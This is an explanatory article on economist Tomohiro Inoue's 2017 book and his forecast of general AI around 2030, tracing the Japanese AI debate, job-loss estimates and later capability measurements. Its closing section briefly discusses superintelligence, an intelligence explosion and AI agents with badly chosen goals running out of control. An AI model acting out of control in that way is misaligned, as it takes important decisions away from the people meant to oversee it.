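# Tomohiro Inoue's 2017 book "Artificial Superintelligence" and his forecast of general AI around 2030

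## The book, its author and the Japanese debate about AI

*Artificial Superintelligence: What Lies Between Life and Machine* (*人工超知能*) is a 316-page book by the Japanese macroeconomist Tomohiro Inoue, which Shuwa System published in July 2017. It is about whether AI can surpass human intelligence. A book-trade summary in the catalogue of the National Diet Library, Japan's national library, describes this as the most basic philosophical debate about AI. The library classes the book under artificial intelligence rather than economics.

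Searches up to December 2026 found no table of contents, preview, review or interview about the book, so its answer to the question and its argument for that answer are not documented online. Inoue wrote and spoke about related subjects before and after 2017, often in detail. Those papers, articles and slides are good evidence of what he thought, but not of what he put in this book.

### From programming to macroeconomics

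Inoue came to economics from computing. According to a biography from Japan's land ministry (国土交通省), he graduated from Keio University's Faculty of Environment and Information Studies in 1997, worked for an IT company, and then studied economics at Waseda University's graduate school, where he received his doctorate in 2011. He gives his undergraduate subject as computer science. After three years as an assistant professor at Waseda, he moved to Komazawa University in 2015 and became an associate professor there in April 2017, three months before the book appeared. His early publications include a textbook on the programming language Java and a book on "helicopter money", the idea that the state should create money and give it directly to the public.

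In February 2015 Inoue and Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the RIKEN institute, founded a study group on AI and society (AI社会論研究会). Inoue also sat on a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications panel that examined the spread of networked AI. Such bodies were new. Matsuo and Nishida recount in *人工知能と倫理* that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set up an ethics committee in 2014, the communications ministry's research institute began similar discussions in 2015, and the Cabinet Office set up a panel on AI and human society in May 2016.

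Inoue's reputation rests on a bestseller of July 2016, 『人工知能と経済の未来』 ("AI and the Future of the Economy"), whose subtitle refers to a great collapse of employment in 2030. Ten years later he summarized its argument on one slide of *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方*, a presentation for the communications ministry. He predicted that general AI would appear around 2030. Explosive growth would become possible, but AI would cause severe unemployment, and demand might fall so far behind supply that the economy would sink into a deflationary slump. The state would therefore need to pay a basic income, a regular and equal sum for everyone without conditions. *人，至高性，星の時間* (徐 2018), a reading guide for engineering students at Kindai University, notes that the book's last chapter turns to the French writer Georges Bataille, who contrasted usefulness with "sovereignty", the worth of things that serve no purpose.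 Inoue wanted readers to think about sovereignty in a world with little work left.

*Artificial Superintelligence* followed exactly a year after the bestseller. Inoue then published books on basic income, AI unemployment, monetary theory, cash benefits, the metaverse and what he calls the pure mechanised economy (純粋機械化経済), in which machines produce goods without human labour. Nearly all of these are about money and work, but the 2017 book is not, going by its catalogue summary. It is also less prominent, and the author's note in Inoue (2025), *なぜAI時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？*, an article on how AI will change office work, lists seven of his books but not this one.

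### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Three terms recur throughout this work. Narrow AI (特化型人工知能) does one task or a few. Inoue's 2025 article gives the examples of a program that can only play shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and a system that can only recognise images. General AI (汎用人工知能, often called AGI) has the kind of range that a single person has, who can play shogi, tell a cat from a dog, do office work and hold a conversation.

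There is less agreement on how well general AI must do each task, and Inoue has changed his own definition. In the 2025 article, general AI handles most tasks that are possible on a computer at least as well as the average specialist in each task. In the 2026 slides, it handles most of what an average worker can do with a PC. This is a lower standard, because an average worker would not be expected to match both accountants and translators at their own work. Both versions leave out physical work, which Inoue assigns to a separate invention, the general-purpose robot. He also notes that others define general AI differently. OpenAI's definition, as he paraphrases it, is AI that can produce about half the value that humanity now creates through economic activity, and some researchers reserve the term for AI capable of a Nobel-winning discovery.

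Inoue rejects that last standard because he distinguishes the height of intelligence, meaning how well a given task is done, from its breadth, meaning the number of tasks. He sees generality as mainly a matter of breadth, though the machine must work at least as well as the average specialist for an employer to be able to use it in place of a person.

Artificial superintelligence (人工超知能) requires a higher level of ability as well as breadth. The philosopher Takayuki Suzuki (2023) describes it as AI with higher intelligence than humans. Oxford University Press, introducing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, warns that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of people could come to depend on machines that surpass them in general intelligence. A shogi program that beats every human champion is not a superintelligence, because it surpasses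 humans only at shogi. General AI at the level of an ordinary competent employee would be enough to cause the economic upheaval that Inoue forecasts, even without superintelligence.

### The debate of 2015 to 2018

At the start of 2015, few people in Japan were interested in the idea that machines might overtake people within a generation. Masahiko Tsukamoto (2015), in *人類とICTの未来*, explained it almost from scratch to readers of the Information Processing Society of Japan's magazine. In his account, computers become more intelligent than people and then do science themselves, and scientific progress, gradual until then, speeds up sharply. This turning point is the "singularity", and Tsukamoto thought that anyone who accepted that computers would become more intelligent than people had to accept that the rest would follow. He observed that the singularity was fairly familiar in Europe and America,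 but that in Japan few people knew of it, it received hardly any research money, and the government ignored it in its long-term science strategy.

The dates came from the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects general AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. In the passage that Tsukamoto quotes, Kurzweil bases the 2045 date on how much computing power money would buy. By the middle of the 2040s, $1,000 would buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second. Spending of about $10<sup>12</sup> a year would then buy a billion such machines, or 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second, which Kurzweil put at about a billion times the power of all human intelligence today. On those figures, one $1,000 computer would equal the whole of humanity in raw calculation. Much of the Japanese argument was about whether raw calculation amounts to intelligence.

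The idea spread quickly, and in August 2016 a committee preparing Japan's school curriculum for 2020 to 2030 cited the 2045 singularity in a footnote, next to a forecast that nearly half of all jobs could be automated. *AI時代を見据えたキャリア教育の考察*, a study of careers education by Kaneo Inoue (not the economist Tomohiro Inoue), reproduces the passage.

Deep learning had made such talk respectable. The method trains many-layered networks on large amounts of data, so that the system learns for itself which features of an image or a sound matter. It had brought sudden progress in recognising both. The best-known Japanese book on it, Yutaka Matsuo's *人工知能は人間を超えるか* ("Will AI Surpass Humans?"), came out in March 2015, and Inoue's book took up almost the same question two years later. Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, did not predict a singularity. In *人工知能の近未来* (2015), a set of interviews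 published by the Japanese policy institute NIRA, he described AI as a subsystem of human society, in which people set the purpose and the machine finds a good way to achieve it. Even if AI passed the level of the human brain, he found it hard to imagine AI building further AI. He was more interested in industry. With its ageing population, Japan needed the productivity more than countries with plenty of labour did, and he thought it could catch up in about two years if it trained engineers in deep learning.

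Hiroshi Yamakawa, who ran the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango, went much further. In the summer of 2013 he began discussing with Matsuo and another researcher, Ichisugi, whether brain-like AI was feasible. By the end of that year they had a study group on "whole brain architecture", a plan to build general AI by imitating the function of each brain region in software and joining the parts. In *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか?* (Yamakawa, 2015), an interview from August of that year, he announced a non-profit organisation, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, to carry the plan forward. Yamakawa took the singularity seriously but pictured it as a period of years or decades, and hoped for a "soft" one that people would notice only after it was over. In the English version of the interview, he also expects AI to speed up growth, widen the gap between countries with and without the technology,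 and perhaps make a basic income necessary. All three ideas are also central to Inoue's work.

The roboticist Takeo Kanade recalls, in Kyoto University's *「人工知能はかならず人間を超える」という確信* (2017), that when he first heard the words "artificial intelligence" in a lecture, he thought it self-evident that machines would surpass people. Osamu Sakura, who studies science and society, said in the NIRA interviews that machines had long ago surpassed people in physical matters, since cars outrun them and computers out-calculate them. He saw no reason to assume that machines would become hostile if they also surpassed people in intelligence.

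Noriko Arai, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, directed a project to get an AI system into the University of Tokyo. Over two years, her team had it sit mock entrance examinations. It reached a standardised score of about 50 in each subject, on a scale where 50 is the average and ten points are one standard deviation. With a careful choice of subjects, that gave it an 80% chance of admission to 80% of Japan's private universities. Arai told NIRA that deep learning resembles principal component analysis, a statistical technique for reducing data to its main patterns, and cannot arrive at meaning. But a system that understands nothing can still do the work of a middling graduate, and Arai was worried about jobs. She thought AI might replace only some 30% of white-collar posts if the score stopped at about 53, but that society would look different if it went past 55 or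 towards 60.

The information scientist Toru Nishigaki, who had followed AI since the 1980s, doubted the debate's framing. Hitachi's *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ* presents him as a cool observer of the excitement over the game-playing program AlphaGo and the year 2045. In his 2018 book *AI Genron*, which Katsuya Yamamoto reviewed, Nishigaki draws on technology and philosophy to examine what AI can and cannot do, and he bases his argument on the difference between living things and machines.

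Meanwhile official and private bodies were putting numbers on the job losses. Kaneo Inoue collects the main ones:

| Estimate | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nomura Research Institute with Michael Osborne of Oxford, 2015 | share of Japan's workforce that AI and robots could replace, on a horizon of 10 to 20 years | 49% |
| Economy ministry, April 2016 | fall in jobs in Japan by fiscal 2030 if the country does nothing | 7.35 million |
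| Economy ministry, April 2016 | the same, with reforms to regulation and education and more cooperation between companies | 1.61 million |
| McKinsey, as *Forbes* reported it in December 2017 | jobs in Japan that automation could take by 2030 | about 30 million |

These figures measure different things. The Nomura and Oxford percentage covers work that machines could technically take over, though employers may have reasons not to use them. The ministry estimated a fall in employment, and automation was only part of its concern. It also warned that if foreign companies controlled the key AI, Japanese firms would become their subcontractors and well-paid work would leave the country. Japan's population is also shrinking, and Kaneo Inoue cited a forecast that the labour force would contract by nearly 10 million over the following 15 years or so. Given that decline, even the ministry's worse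 case does not obviously mean mass unemployment, and he argued that with enough retraining the loss of jobs and the loss of workers could largely offset each other.

### Where Inoue stood

All these estimates more or less assumed that AI would stay narrow. Kaneo Inoue makes this point about Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby, American writers whose advice on working alongside machines he recommends. They expected advanced general AI only in 40 to 50 years. He refers readers to just one book, Tomohiro Inoue's bestseller, for the opposing view that it would arrive around 2030.

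Inoue's *第二の大分岐*, a paper for the 2016 conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, takes the 2030 date from the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, which expected the research to be within sight of its goal by then. The paper assumes that general AI will appear and will be a close substitute for human labour, and derives the consequences for growth and for the gap between countries. An earlier version, Inoue (2015), and a journal article from the same year as the book, Inoue (2017), both in *The Second Great Divergence*, have the same form and extend the argument to employment and the distribution of income. Both abstracts centre on the conditional claim that if general AI substitutes perfectly for human labour, a new type of economy results.

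Inoue differed from the other participants in using a growth model to connect the engineering of general AI with its effects on jobs. Yamakawa had an engineering programme but only a sketch of the economics, and the economy ministry and Nomura had job figures that did not account for general AI. Inoue could read the engineers' work because he had trained in their field. His forecast could be wrong in two separate ways. General AI might arrive in 2027 or 2060 without affecting his economic reasoning. But if machines can never do certain kinds of human work, they will not fully replace human workers, and his model will not describe the actual economy. The question in the catalogue summary of the 2017 book directly concerns this second possibility.

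## The forecast of general AI around 2030

In his 2016 conference paper, Inoue takes the year 2030 from Yamakawa's Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. He did not calculate the date himself, and he mentions it in a single sentence without arguing for it.

That sentence is more cautious than the forecast that made Inoue well known. The Initiative expected its research to reach, by 2030, the stage called 目処が立つ in Japanese, when researchers can see how they will finish the work. Further on, Inoue makes the stronger assumption that general AI appears around 2030 and considers what would follow. In August 2016 he spoke at a business event alongside Koichi Takahashi, the Initiative's vice-chair and co-founder of Inoue's study group. Hitachi's report of the event, *「人工知能の経済学」視点で考える第4次産業革命*, says general AI will be "completed" by about 2030, but attributes this only to what people say. Inoue's bestseller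 also predicted that it would appear around then. These popular versions went further than their source, because a project within sight of its goal in 2030 could easily deliver in 2035.

### How brain modules would add up to general AI

Engineers can combine computing mechanisms in a vast number of ways, and nobody knows which would produce general intelligence. The brain is one design that works, and engineers who keep to its layout have far fewer designs to try. Whole brain architecture follows that layout at the level of regions, with a separate machine-learning program for each region, such as the neocortex or hippocampus. Whole brain emulation is far more demanding because it reproduces the entire network of about 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses in software.

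Takahashi told the audience that nobody had yet proved the approach would work. As Hitachi reports it, he split the plan into three hypotheses:

- **The brain divides into modules.** The evidence for this was fairly good on a large scale. Neurons in the neocortex form columns, and researchers had mapped connections between them. On a small scale, it was hard to say where one module ended and another began.
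- **Each region can be written as a learning program.** Engineers would have to list everything the region does, or find one consistent principle that produces all of it. Takahashi did not take it for granted that they could.
- **The joined modules will think.** A deep learning module that recognises objects seems different in kind from the cognition of a whole brain. Joining several learning programs also raised problems that ordinary software engineering had never had to deal with.

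The plan needed all three to be true. Neither the event report nor Inoue's paper contains a trend or track record from which to derive the year 2030, so the date is best read as a research group's target.

The Initiative later reorganised the work because the neuroscience was too extensive and complicated for one person to design software for a whole brain. It separated the task of mapping the brain's components, and the information flowing between them, from the task of programming each component. Yuuji Ichisugi, who took part in Yamakawa's first discussions, is still pursuing a similar idea. In *Designing a brain-like AGI architecture*, Ichisugi, Takahashi and colleagues describe a system organised around a set of action rules that plays the part of the prefrontal cortex. The rules change the state of the other components, such as the memory stores, and control what information passes between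 them. The system is supposed to learn the rules by itself, partly through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The team had tested the parts individually and thought it could join them, but had not yet done so. Joining the parts was the hardest step in the 2016 plan.

### The 2018 timeline

In lecture slides from 2018, Inoue divides the future into three periods: narrow AI until 2030, whole brain architecture from 2030 to 2120, and whole brain emulation after that. He writes that all existing AI was narrow and that research on general AI had only just started. The 90-year middle period matters to him because he thinks people keep some advantages over any machine that is not a full copy of a brain.

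The later part of this timeline has held up so far. Carboncopies, an organisation that works towards brain emulation, reports complete wiring diagrams for the fruit fly and the zebrafish, and large datasets for parts of mouse and human brains. It now considers the main difficulty to be building and checking working models based on such data. This progress is still a long way from a running copy of a human brain.

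In September 2018 Inoue gave Japan's land ministry a different reason to expect general AI, based on language rather than brain regions. According to the ministry's summary of the talk, he cited a prediction that AI would grasp the meaning of words around 2025, and said that general AI might then appear. He added that many AI researchers doubted anyone could develop it. He considered language the great weakness of AI at the time, because machines could not understand it accurately and had particular trouble with abstract concepts. Banks, he said, could automate early because their work is mostly numerical.

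Progress on this point was at least as fast as Inoue had predicted. By 2025, he judged that systems such as ChatGPT answered a broad range of economics questions more accurately than the average economist, although they could not yet do an economist's research. The practical obstacle he described in 2018, that AI could not be trusted with work done in words, had largely disappeared, though one can dispute whether such systems understand anything.

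### To 2027 and back to 2030

Inoue's 2025 article dropped whole brain architecture. He now said general AI would come from further development of generative AI and of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. He listed other people's forecasts as evidence of when it would arrive. Elon Musk expected general AI before 2029, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, speaking after his 2024 Nobel Prize, expected it in five to 20 years. Inoue was struck that such dates kept moving earlier, and thought they were converging on 2027. His two main examples were *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. He warned readers not to take such forecasts on trust, but concluded that general AI in 2027 would not be surprising.

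This reading made the forecasters sound surer than they were. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) explaining that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster who thinks general AI could arrive in any of the next 20 years, with 2027 the most likely, can still put most of the probability after 2027. Inoue also hedged in his article. A diagram puts general AI at "2027?", while the text outlines a roadmap in which it arrives by 2030 and general-purpose robots follow during the 2030s.

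In Inoue's 2026 slides for the communications ministry, the same diagram again gives "around 2030?". The slides still present Aschenbrenner's essay and *AI 2027*, along with the view of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that general AI is a few years away. So Inoue knew of the early dates and did not adopt them. He gives no reason for the change, and it is odd because he lowered his standard for general AI at the same time, which should bring the date forward. The new diagram also includes an AI scientist, artificial superintelligence and an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement.

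### Three definitions against the AI of December 2026

Whether the forecast comes true depends heavily on which of Inoue's definitions one uses.

| Year | General AI is AI that can... | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | use its intelligence in many kinds of situation, as people do | Arguably here for work on a computer, but not for physical work |
| 2025 | do most tasks possible on a computer at least as well as the average specialist in each | Here for much of programming, but not shown across occupations |
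| 2026 | do most of what an average worker can do with a PC | The closest to being here, with doubts about long and messy work |

The 2018 wording does not specify a level of skill or a number of tasks. A single model can now write, translate, program, interpret images and hold a spoken conversation, which looks like intelligence in many kinds of situation. Inoue evidently wanted more, because he listed those abilities in 2025 and still put general AI in the future. In the 2018 talk he also imagined general AI in robots that could do all the housework or all of a carer's work, and by that standard general AI clearly does not exist yet.

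Measurements exist for the later definitions, but only for some kinds of work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, gives models tasks that people have also done and measures each task's length by how long the people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It also reports that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, and that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation. If this pace holds for another year, the longest horizon will reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

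The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But people differ widely in speed, and a systematic error as large as that difference would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours would then become as short as about 12 hours or as long as about 62.

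METR's tasks also show where models are weak. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that the reinforcement learning used to train them works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but less well where success is vague or slow to confirm.

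These failures count against the 2025 definition, since an average specialist in test design produces usable tests. They matter much less under the 2026 definition, because an average office worker never designs an AI evaluation or grades philosophy. But METR chose tasks that bear on AI research, so its results give little evidence of how well AI can do accounting, sales or personnel work. Also, few employers would accept a worker who finishes a job only half the time.

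Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate how well AI does real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths predicted from METR's chart and a general index of AI capability are 33 times what OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times what Google observes.

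A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or a year and a half at METR's pace. A constant lag of that size between benchmarks and real work would not threaten Inoue's date. Naam's more serious finding is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. If that continues, AI could do very well on tests for years before it could do most of an ordinary office job.

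### What other forecasters expect now

At the end of 2026, a forecast of general AI around 2030 is no longer early. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October that general AI was two to three years away, which would put it in late 2028 or 2029.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects general AI sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is a much higher standard than any of Inoue's definitions for computer work, so if their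 estimate is right, general AI in his 2025 or 2026 sense is at least that likely to exist by then.

Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not be surprised by a speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had given such a speed-up a chance of less than 4%. A forecast that moved this far because of one report could move back. Still, the group's simpler calculations, which extrapolate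 different trends, all predict the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

### Credit for the date and credit for the reasoning

In 2030, it will be fair to judge Inoue's forecast by what he meant in 2016, when he expected machines equipped with general AI to replace most human labour. Software that can do an average worker's PC tasks would meet his 2026 definition but fall well short of his 2016 expectation.

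If general AI does arrive around 2030, Inoue will have been right about the date, but for a mostly wrong reason. The Initiative expected general AI to come from modules modelled on brain regions, and Inoue's 2018 slides named the whole period after 2030 after that method. Progress since then has come from large language models, which are not built that way. Inoue also borrowed the year, so a correct forecast would be weak evidence that he could predict when new technology would arrive.

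He would still deserve some credit. The prediction about language that he relayed in 2018 was much closer to what happened than the brain modules were, and he saw that general AI might follow from it. He also took a short timescale seriously when many AI researchers doubted that general AI was possible, and when Davenport and Kirby put it 40 to 50 years away. It makes no difference to his economics whether general AI resembles a brain, as long as it can replace workers.

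The version of the forecast Inoue has held since 2025 is better explained than the earlier one, because it starts from generative AI and agents. But by 2025 the technology was in wide use and prominent researchers had published earlier dates than his, so he would deserve much less credit for being right.

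## Whether machines can surpass human intelligence

In talks and articles from 2016 to 2026, Inoue answers the 2017 book's question fairly consistently. He argues that AI can surpass people at most tasks but will lack something human until engineers can copy a whole brain, so some work will stay with people. This is a reconstruction from those talks and articles, not a summary of the book.

The source closest in date to the book is a panel discussion by Inoue, Saito and colleagues (2017), *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"? (Part 1)*, which appeared five months after it. Inoue said there that general AI could take over almost all occupations, but that jobs requiring creativity, management or hospitality would not disappear easily. In August 2016, at an event reported by Hitachi, he said that general AI built by the whole brain architecture method could not get over the "wall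 of life" (生命の壁), because it would only imitate the brain. This is the phrase closest to the book's subtitle, "What Lies Between Life and Machine". The book may well have developed the idea, but a subtitle is weak evidence for the argument of a 316-page book.

### The wall of life

Inoue makes the argument most fully in his 2025 article. Today's AI runs on neural networks, whose small-scale structure resembles that of a nervous system, but no AI system copies the brain's whole network of neurons and synapses. AI therefore has no itch, boredom or pleasure of its own to draw on, and can learn about human feelings only from data about what people have already expressed.

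Inoue calls the recorded part of human taste "manifest sensibility" and the unrecorded part "latent sensibility". People can explore the latent part by looking at something new and consulting their own brains to see whether they like it, while AI has only the manifest part. Whole brain emulation would remove this limit, but Inoue notes that the leading forecasts put it in the 22nd century.

In his 2026 slides, Inoue describes the missing element as a cycle of experience, will and value judgement, which people carry out with their whole bodies. He accepts that AI, given enough data, can show something like a will, talk about experiences and make value judgements. But he denies that it can make new and original value judgements of a human kind, and concludes that it cannot produce truly original content, products or businesses.

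### Impressionist painting and the back-scratcher

The 2025 article describes a hypothetical AI system that has studied every picture made before the first Impressionist works appear. Inoue doubts that the system could discover the appeal of these new works, because nothing in its data shows that people like such pictures, whereas a person can discover it by looking at them.

But people did not quickly agree about the Impressionists either, and many critics ridiculed them when they first exhibited together in 1874. You can learn what you like by consulting your own brain, but other people may like something else. A narrower version of Inoue's point still holds, which is that neither a human nor a machine can be sure that pictures have an audience until somebody looks at them and responds.

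Inoue uses the back-scratcher as an everyday example. Someone with an unpleasant itch they cannot reach decides to make a tool. They try a prototype, find that it does not relieve the itch, and revise it. Inoue argues that AI could learn of the problem only if people posted about it online or told it directly, and that only a person could confirm that the tool worked.

This shows that inventors need information from people, but not that the inventor has to be a person. Engineers with good hearing design hearing aids by asking and testing the people who need them. An AI system could likewise read complaints, propose a tool, send prototypes to volunteers and revise the design. People would then contribute by having an itch and reporting it, which may not amount to a job. Inoue could rightly reply that people often cannot describe what they want until they see it, but a machine that makes prototypes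 cheaply can show them many.

### Creativity, management and hospitality

Inoue uses the abbreviation CMH for the work he expects humans to keep doing. Creativity includes writing novels, making films, research and development, and product planning. Management includes running companies and factories, and hospitality includes care work, nursing, hotel work and massage.

This list is nearly the same in 2016 and 2026, but the reasons for it have changed. In 2016 the reason was the wall of life. In 2018, according to the land ministry's summary, it was that AI copes badly with unforeseen events. Inoue said that the more novel a product is, the less AI can tell whether it will sell, while people can judge this to some extent from their senses and desires. Yamakawa expected general AI to overcome the difficulty with unforeseen events, describing it in the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding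 AGI* (2017) as AI that can solve problems its designers had not anticipated. By 2026 Inoue had added the danger of AI running out of control. These reasons are compatible, but each needs checking separately.

Inoue never said that CMH jobs were safe. In 2016 he gave the example of bartenders, who entertain customers as well as serve them. He thought general AI would not have quite the same hospitality as a person, but that it would keep learning by imitating people and might well overtake them. He expected it to outperform some bartenders but not others. So a machine could be better at a person's job even though the wall of life stops it from being the same as a person.

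The thesis also fits awkwardly with his economics. In the 2017 journal article, the employment rate approaches 0% if general AI substitutes perfectly for human labour. If some human work has no perfect substitute, that result is an extreme case that the real economy would approach but not reach.

### Nishigaki's difference in kind

Inoue thinks the gap between machines and living things depends on how much of the brain engineers have copied, so a complete copy could presumably close it. Toru Nishigaki makes a stronger claim in *AI Genron*. According to Yamamoto's review, Nishigaki regards a machine as an open system that follows rules that other people set and an observer can in principle inspect. He regards a living thing as a closed system that governs itself. In his view, it changes its own rules as it adapts to its surroundings, and also changes how it makes those changes, which no outside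 observer can see or fully predict.

Nishigaki doubts that deep learning produces concepts. When Google's network learned to pick out cats, he argues, the way it sorted images merely happened to match a human category. Human categories can depend on more than appearance, as when Japanese supermarkets sell farmed yellowtail as *hamachi* and wild yellowtail as *buri*. He also argues that a machine working from past data can only choose among possibilities already in its model, while a living thing has to survive in situations unlike any in its past. Finally, he finds Kurzweil's hope of reaching superhuman intelligence by copying the brain contradictory, because the brain is imperfect and a copy of it would not lead to perfect knowledge.

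This last objection is the weakest. A copied brain that ran a thousand times faster could outperform the original without perfect knowledge. The difference between open and closed systems is a more serious objection, but it does not show which will perform better. The distinction is also less clear than it looks, because the rules a large neural network uses to answer a question come from training and are not written by anyone. Engineers who can read every number in the network often cannot say what those rules are.

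Nishigaki accepts that inspection is difficult in practice, so he argues from what is possible in principle. But a brain is also a physical system, so he needs a deeper reason than complexity for why its rules are hidden. His reason is that brain science describes a mind only from outside and misses the world that a living thing constructs from within. He may be right about that, but an employer observes only outward behavior.

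### The reply from behaviour

Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, such as connecting perceptions with other states and with actions, rather than by what it is made of. If they are right, something quite unlike a brain could have a mind. A chapter of *未来技術の倫理* ("The Ethics of Future Technology") traces the background to the mid-20th century, when the concept of information encouraged people to place humans and machines on a single spectrum.

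Geoffrey Hinton takes a similar position. Slides from a 2025 seminar at Japan's Ministry of Finance quote him as saying that people have no ability that AI cannot have, and that AI should be able to reproduce any of our traits. The AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara, speaking at the same ministry in April 2025, pointed out that nobody can list everything that counts as intelligence. He suggested that if everyone who spent time with a robot like the cartoon character Astro Boy agreed that it had human-level intelligence, its abilities would count as intelligence.

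Takuya Matsuda, an astrophysicist who took up AI research at 70, made a more modest claim on the 2017 panel with Inoue. He said that "weak AI", meaning AI without consciousness, would be enough to change the world. In Part 2 of the discussion (2017), he added that general AI without consciousness could bring about the singularity. His claim is harder to dispute than functionalism because it requires no theory of the mind.

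Neither reply fully answers Inoue, who already accepts that AI can imitate people where there is data but doubts that it can where there is none. Even if a machine could share human taste without copying the brain, training on text and images would not necessarily produce one.

### Abstract thought in 2026

Inoue's 2018 remark that AI had particular trouble with abstract concepts is easier to test. He concluded from it that humans would tend to keep doing work that requires understanding.

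Mathematics is among the most abstract kinds of work, and in 2026 AI solved problems that had defeated specialists for decades. One was a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He thought that the maximum could grow only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n* raised to any fixed power above 1. *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes how an internal OpenAI model refuted this with results from algebraic number theory. The model constructed arrangements with about *n*<sup>1+ε</sup> such pairs, where ε is about 10<sup>-38</sup>. Even this tiny excess was enough, because the conjecture ruled out any fixed excess. Will Sawin, a human mathematician, soon raised the exponent to about 1.014.

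By August an OpenAI model had solved ten more significant problems, Aaronson (2026) reports in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. One concerned how the chance of winning falls when players who can use quantum effects play many copies of a game at once. Yuen (2026) recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he spent a couple of years on this subject as a graduate student, and that it led to some of his proudest work. Another of the ten concerned how hard it is to find even an approximate answer to the Closest Vector Problem, the task of finding the point of a regular lattice nearest to a given point.

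These results count heavily against Inoue's 2018 claim. He was predicting which work would stay with people, so his claim should be judged by what the systems can prove, whether or not they understand it. Quanta Magazine describes an AI-discovered object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. A formal proof gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but one of them, Abouzaid, said the effort to digest the argument had only just begun. People therefore still had to work to understand the discovery.

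The discovery of an object that an influential paper had ruled out also poses a problem for Nishigaki's view that machines only choose among possibilities already in their models. He could answer that every theorem follows from axioms fixed in advance, so a proof creates nothing really new. This would save his view, but the view would then be compatible with machines doing all of mathematics.

The proofs are much weaker evidence about whether AI can judge what people will want. A computer can check a proof without human judgment, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from each result. The only way to check whether a new kind of film will move an audience is to show it to one. In Inoue's terms, the mathematical results show great height of intelligence at one kind of task. His 2025 chart places scientific discovery alongside shogi, conversation and operating a web browser,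 and superintelligence would need great height across nearly all of that breadth.

### Superintelligence and the decisions people must keep

An intelligence explosion might produce that breadth quickly. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still.

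Inoue's 2026 timeline gives no separate dates for AI scientists, the intelligence explosion or superintelligence. He reports Aschenbrenner's forecast that superintelligence would arrive two or three years after general AI, once general AI was doing the research, but does not say whether he agrees.

The wall of life would not prevent this. A machine that cannot tell whether people will like a new style of painting may fall short of Good's definition, but it could still be excellent at designing AI, which depends much more on mathematics and programming. Inoue now seems to expect something like this. In *How will artificial general intelligence change the economy?* (2025), he predicts that automating scientific research will speed up technological progress, and the 2026 slides warn of a crisis for scientists. Yet the slides also list research and development as work that will remain human.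 He may mean that people will choose the questions and AI will do the research. According to the communications ministry's minutes of his April 2026 talk, he said the first question would always come from a person.

The slides also give a new reason why some work must stay human. As long as AI might run out of control, people need to keep making the important decisions, which is itself work. Inoue therefore considers two common claims contradictory, that advanced AI might run out of control and destroy humanity and that it will take every job.

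Inoue describes AI agents as programs that pursue goals autonomously. Such a program could run out of control if its goal were badly chosen, even though it has no human will.

The argument is flawed because it moves from what people must do to what they will do. The danger gives people a good reason to keep the important decisions for themselves, but they may hand them over anyway, and then both claims could come true. The more decisions people give up, the harder it becomes to stop a system that goes wrong.

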